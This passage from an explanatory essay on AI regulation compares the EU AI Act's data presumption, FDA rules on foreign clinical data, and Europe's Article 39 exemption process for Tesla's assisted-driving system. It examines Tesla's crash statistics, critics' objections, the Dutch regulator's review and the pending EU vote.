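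Suppose an American company wants to sell German employers a program that ranks job applicants. Many skilled German workers trained as apprentices, which is less common in the United States. The company could add German CVs to its training and test data and then rely on the presumption. Austrian CVs might also work, because the data can come from elsewhere as long as they reflect the German setting.

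The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so a developer must still meet the Act's other requirements, including those on bias and accuracy. It also depends on what the data contain rather than how well the product works, so a developer could include plenty of German CVs, find that the program ranks former apprentices badly, and still satisfy this provision. The Act doesn't specify how finely to divide a setting, so a developer might treat Germany as one setting, or Munich and rural Saxony as two. Developers assess their own compliance for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, so they are the first to make that choice.

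None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties largely don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law.

### Foreign clinical data in the United States

The FDA can approve a high-risk medical device on foreign clinical data alone. Its rule on premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.15, requires that the data be applicable to the US population and US medical practice, that the investigators have recognized competence, and that the FDA be able to confirm that the data are valid, by inspecting the study site if necessary. Another rule, 21 CFR 812.28, requires foreign studies to follow good clinical practice, which includes ethical review and informed consent.

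The condition about medical practice matters as much as the one about population. If Google applied with its Thai data on retinal screening, it would have to explain why the results should hold for American patients and in American clinics. The case for clinics could be harder to make, because so many photographs from American primary care are unreadable.

Most AI devices reach the US market by a different route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data that represent the people the device is meant for in age, sex, race and ethnicity, and reporting results for separate groups.

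The American condition is stricter than the European presumption in one respect, because a company that relies on foreign data has to argue that its results will carry over, while the right kind of data is enough to satisfy Article 42(1). Neither sets a numerical standard for how similar two populations must be.

### How one country's approval spreads in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on highways and in cities while the driver watches and remains responsible. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas European authorities must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. European authorities therefore had American data on FSD to consider, but no American approval to recognize.

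FSD doesn't comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, so Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres on its own without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one for highways and one for other roads. The other three concern manoeuvres when the driver seems inattentive, cornering forces, and driving above the detected speed limit.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation allows such exemptions for new technology. The procedure has several steps:

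1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority and presents test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require.
2. That authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other countries can accept the provisional approval for their own territory.
4. The European Commission decides whether to authorize the approval for the whole EU, after a vote by the member states. A vote in favour needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population.

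The Netherlands provisionally approved Tesla's assisted-driving system in April 2026. By late November, nearly a dozen other countries had approved it too, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Ford had already used the same procedure, Article 39, for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but that approval didn't extend to city streets.

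### Tesla's evidence

Tesla argues that Regulation 171 suits systems that follow fixed rules, whereas FSD learned to drive by imitating good human drivers. It says some of the regulation's limits prevent safe manoeuvres. It also argues that regulators should judge the car, the driver and the driver-monitoring camera together, because a driver can correct the system's mistakes.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulators, relies mainly on North American data. From January to October 2025, owners there drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD on the hardware that Tesla wants to use in Europe. Tesla counted a crash as major if it set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and attributed it to FSD if the system had been on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The table gives major crashes per million miles. The columns for human drivers cover people driving Teslas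 with modern safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | People, North America | FSD, North America | People, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Other main roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.252 |
| Busier urban streets | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.619 |

In North America, major crashes were 40–69% less frequent with FSD. The advantage was smaller when FSD's North American crash rate was compared with that of European drivers. It was 43% lower on main roads and 16% lower on busier urban streets, with no detectable difference on highways or local streets.

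Tesla also tested the system in Europe. Its trained drivers covered nearly a million miles without a crash that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. On three of the four types of road, the car's automatic emergency braking came on at least 70% less often than when European owners drove themselves. Tesla also designed difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, none of which it had used for training. The system passed 99% of about 233,000 tests at junctions, crossings and other points along these routes, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

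### Doubts about the statistics

Some criticisms of Tesla's figures would apply even if European and American roads were identical. Tesla has claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers quoted in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) objected that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with national figures that include milder crashes, and its cars with the much older average American car. Tesla also told regulators that cars using FSD go more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers objected to this claim because it unrealistically assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country.

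The dashboard also compares FSD with people driving modern Teslas on the same types of road, which partly addresses these criticisms. But in that comparison, FSD's advantage falls from seven or ten times to between 1.7 and 3.2 times. Some of the remaining advantage may come from when owners choose to use the system. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or driving difficulty. If owners switch FSD off in snow or at awkward junctions, the figures for human drivers include more of the hardest miles.

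The European sample is too small to measure crash rates, as seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). Going by Tesla's own figures, European owners driving themselves on the same mix of roads would have about one major crash every 4 million miles, so they would have a 78% chance of driving a million miles without one. Tesla's record of no major crashes is also compatible with a crash rate about 12 times theirs. A test would need about 100 million miles to have a good chance of detecting that FSD had halved major crashes.

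Tesla relied instead on substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking and use of the horn and indicators. The researchers told Reuters that hard braking can be a reasonable substitute, though its relation to crash rates isn't well established, and that horn and indicator use are poor ones. They also said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

The 99% pass rate is based on 233,000 tests from 611 drives along six routes, so the car met the same junctions repeatedly. About 2,270 tests failed because the safety driver took over, or roughly one failure for every 10 km driven. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, since one takeover could cause several overlapping tests to fail. Tesla also chose these routes for their difficulty.

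### Doubts about the move to European roads

Even if the American figures are exactly right, their meaning for Europe depends on why European Tesla owners have 38–45% fewer major crashes per mile than North American ones, and American data can't settle that. If European roads are easier, FSD should crash less there too. If it kept its proportional advantage, its highway rate would fall to about 0.064 per million miles, well below the European drivers' 0.117. If European drivers are more careful, FSD's rate might stay near 0.118, in which case it would make highways no safer. More careful drivers might also supervise the system better, which would lower its rate somewhat.

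RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD use different software and aren't comparable. That weakens the case for relying on Tesla's American miles, since many of them were driven with a somewhat different product.

Tesla's emergency-braking figures are a more specific reason for caution. On North American local streets, emergency braking came on 56 times per million miles with FSD and 344 times with people driving. On European local streets, it came on 683 times with FSD and 654 times with people driving. The rate for people was less than twice as high in Europe, but the rate for FSD was 12 times as high. Tesla describes FSD's European rate as marginally above the human one, which is true but leaves out the change from North America.

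The European figure comes from only 37 events in 54,000 miles, across several software versions. Tesla had also trained its test drivers to intervene as little as possible, so they may have let the car brake where an owner would have taken over. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On highways and main roads, FSD's emergency braking was less frequent in Europe than in North America, so any problem seems to be mostly in towns.

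Traffic rules also differ between regions. Tesla wanted FSD to be able to exceed the speed limit it detects, partly because it can misread the limit and driving far below the speed of traffic is dangerous. In 98% of sampled European cases where FSD was speeding, it went no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. But every sampled case had another vehicle nearby, so the analysis doesn't cover empty roads, and it compares FSD's speed with that of other drivers rather than with the legal limit.

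The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organization, objects to this standard. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), it asks governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. The dispute is about concept shift, because the two sides disagree about the right speed for the same stretch of road.

ETSC also argues that the more capable a system seems, the harder drivers find it to keep watching the road, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). Tesla's evidence from Europe suggests otherwise, since more than 90% of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, window or screen before the car changed lanes. Those drivers were professionals in engineering vehicles, although Tesla says it found consistent results on demonstration drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers. Neither result shows how an owner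 behaves after six months of uneventful commuting.

### The Dutch regulator's reasons

RDW says that it checked Tesla's account for itself. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs of its own. RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, had its own experts review the statistics, and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD. It compared these test cars with recent Teslas that met European rules and didn't have FSD.

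RDW based its comparison on European driving, which answers part of the concern about relying on American data. It also argues that strict driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, and it has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. But a thousand test runs can reveal only fairly common faults, and the European mileage is still too small to measure serious crashes. RDW says it can't publish some of the information it used because of commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

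Reuters also questioned RDW's independence. It reviewed correspondence and found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the examination less intensive, and had some success in influencing the methods. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence.

Actual use may soon provide better evidence than either side has now. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval, without relevant incidents. Over that distance, people driving themselves would have about four major crashes on average on Tesla's test mix of roads, or about two if all the driving was on highways. Having none would be encouraging if FSD was on the whole time, but RDW doesn't say which incidents it counts as relevant.

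In a letter, ETSC (2026) asked transport ministers not to recognize the Dutch approval until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads and someone other than Tesla had publicly answered ETSC's questions. At the pace of those first weeks, Dutch drivers would take about 16 months to cover 100 million miles. That isn't an unreasonable wait for a decision covering the whole EU, and more cars would shorten it. But if Tesla is right about the system's safety benefits, some people would have crashes in the meantime that it could have prevented.

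### The vote

RDW presented its case to the other countries in May. Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and the product's name, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Tesla has since changed the name. In November RDW approved further changes at Tesla's request, and Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the system will now exceed speed limits by at most 10%. On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

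On 15 December 2026, EU member states may vote on whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software. Germany's transport minister supports quick approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) reports that France intends to vote in favour. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population. In June, Sweden indicated that it might oppose approval because of how the system handles speed limits. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

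The decision would affect more than Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the Commission authorizes the exemption, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the countries discuss this in private, with no formal opportunity for outside groups to comment.

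### What each set of rules would catch

All three sets of rules have a reasonable chance of catching changed *inputs*. The AI Act and the FDA both require developers to compare their data with the intended setting, and road tests in Amsterdam would soon expose a car that couldn't recognize a tram. The vehicle rules are weakest when one country's approval is extended to all 27 EU countries. Finland accounts for only about 40,000 of Tesla's million European test miles, and Tesla's tests on fixed city routes ended in November. RDW did test in extreme weather, but a Finnish regulator would want to know how much of that testing was on ice.

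A change in the *right answers* is easier to miss. If an American company trained its hiring program on German CVs labelled by American recruiters, the data would look local, but the labels would reflect American judgments. The FDA's condition about medical practice could expose a similar problem, such as a foreign study that used a different cutoff for heart failure. Road tests catch broken traffic rules only where testers drive. On Tesla's city routes, the car failed none of 252 bus-lane tests in one set of daytime runs and 58 of 291 in another. The 50% speed margin passed the Dutch review in April, and Tesla reduced it only after officials and safety groups in other countries objected. A second review by people who know other roads can therefore be useful even without new tests.

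Changes in *user behaviour* are the hardest to catch before release. Article 10(4) mentions the behavioural setting, but a dataset of CVs doesn't show whether recruiters will overrule the program. The FDA can ask about medical practice, but an accuracy study can miss behaviour like that of the Thai nurses. For cars, RDW's monthly reporting is the best chance of catching such changes, provided Tesla has to report how often ordinary drivers stop paying attention as well as how often they crash.
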